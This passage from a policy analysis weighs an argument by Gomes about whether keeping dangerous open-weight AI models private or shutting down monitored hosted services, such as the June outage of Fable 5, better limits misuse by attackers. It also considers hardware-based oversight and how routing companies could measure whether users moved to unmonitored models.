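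Now suppose the same 100 attackers would have run an open-weight model on their own computers, but the government stops the developer from publishing it. Nobody would have been monitoring them, so all 100 would have got help. If 30 give up, that number falls to 70, and those 70 may have to settle for a weaker model. Gomes's argument therefore works better against shutting down a well-monitored hosted service, as happened in June, than against keeping dangerous weights private, which is his paper's main subject.

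Gomes replies that restricting open models also hurts many legitimate users, and that governments should make openness safer through hardware. Chips could record what they were running and limit unverified workloads. That would be a real improvement on publishing weights with no supervision, but such chips would take years to develop and spread, and older chips without these features would keep working. Gomes also concedes that some people who want to evade oversight will do so even where supervised alternatives exist, and they are the people who matter most for this purpose.

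Companies that route requests to many models could measure displacement from the June shutdown by comparing what former Fable 5 customers used during the 18 days it was unavailable with what they used before and after. If most moved to other monitored models, the loss of visibility was small. If many moved to open-weight models on their own hardware and stayed there after Fable 5 returned, Gomes would be right about hosted models, and a government should expect to know less about how people use AI after the next shutdown. Routing companies can't see what happens on private machines, so they would also need to look for customers who disappeared and compare the timing with downloads of open-weight models.
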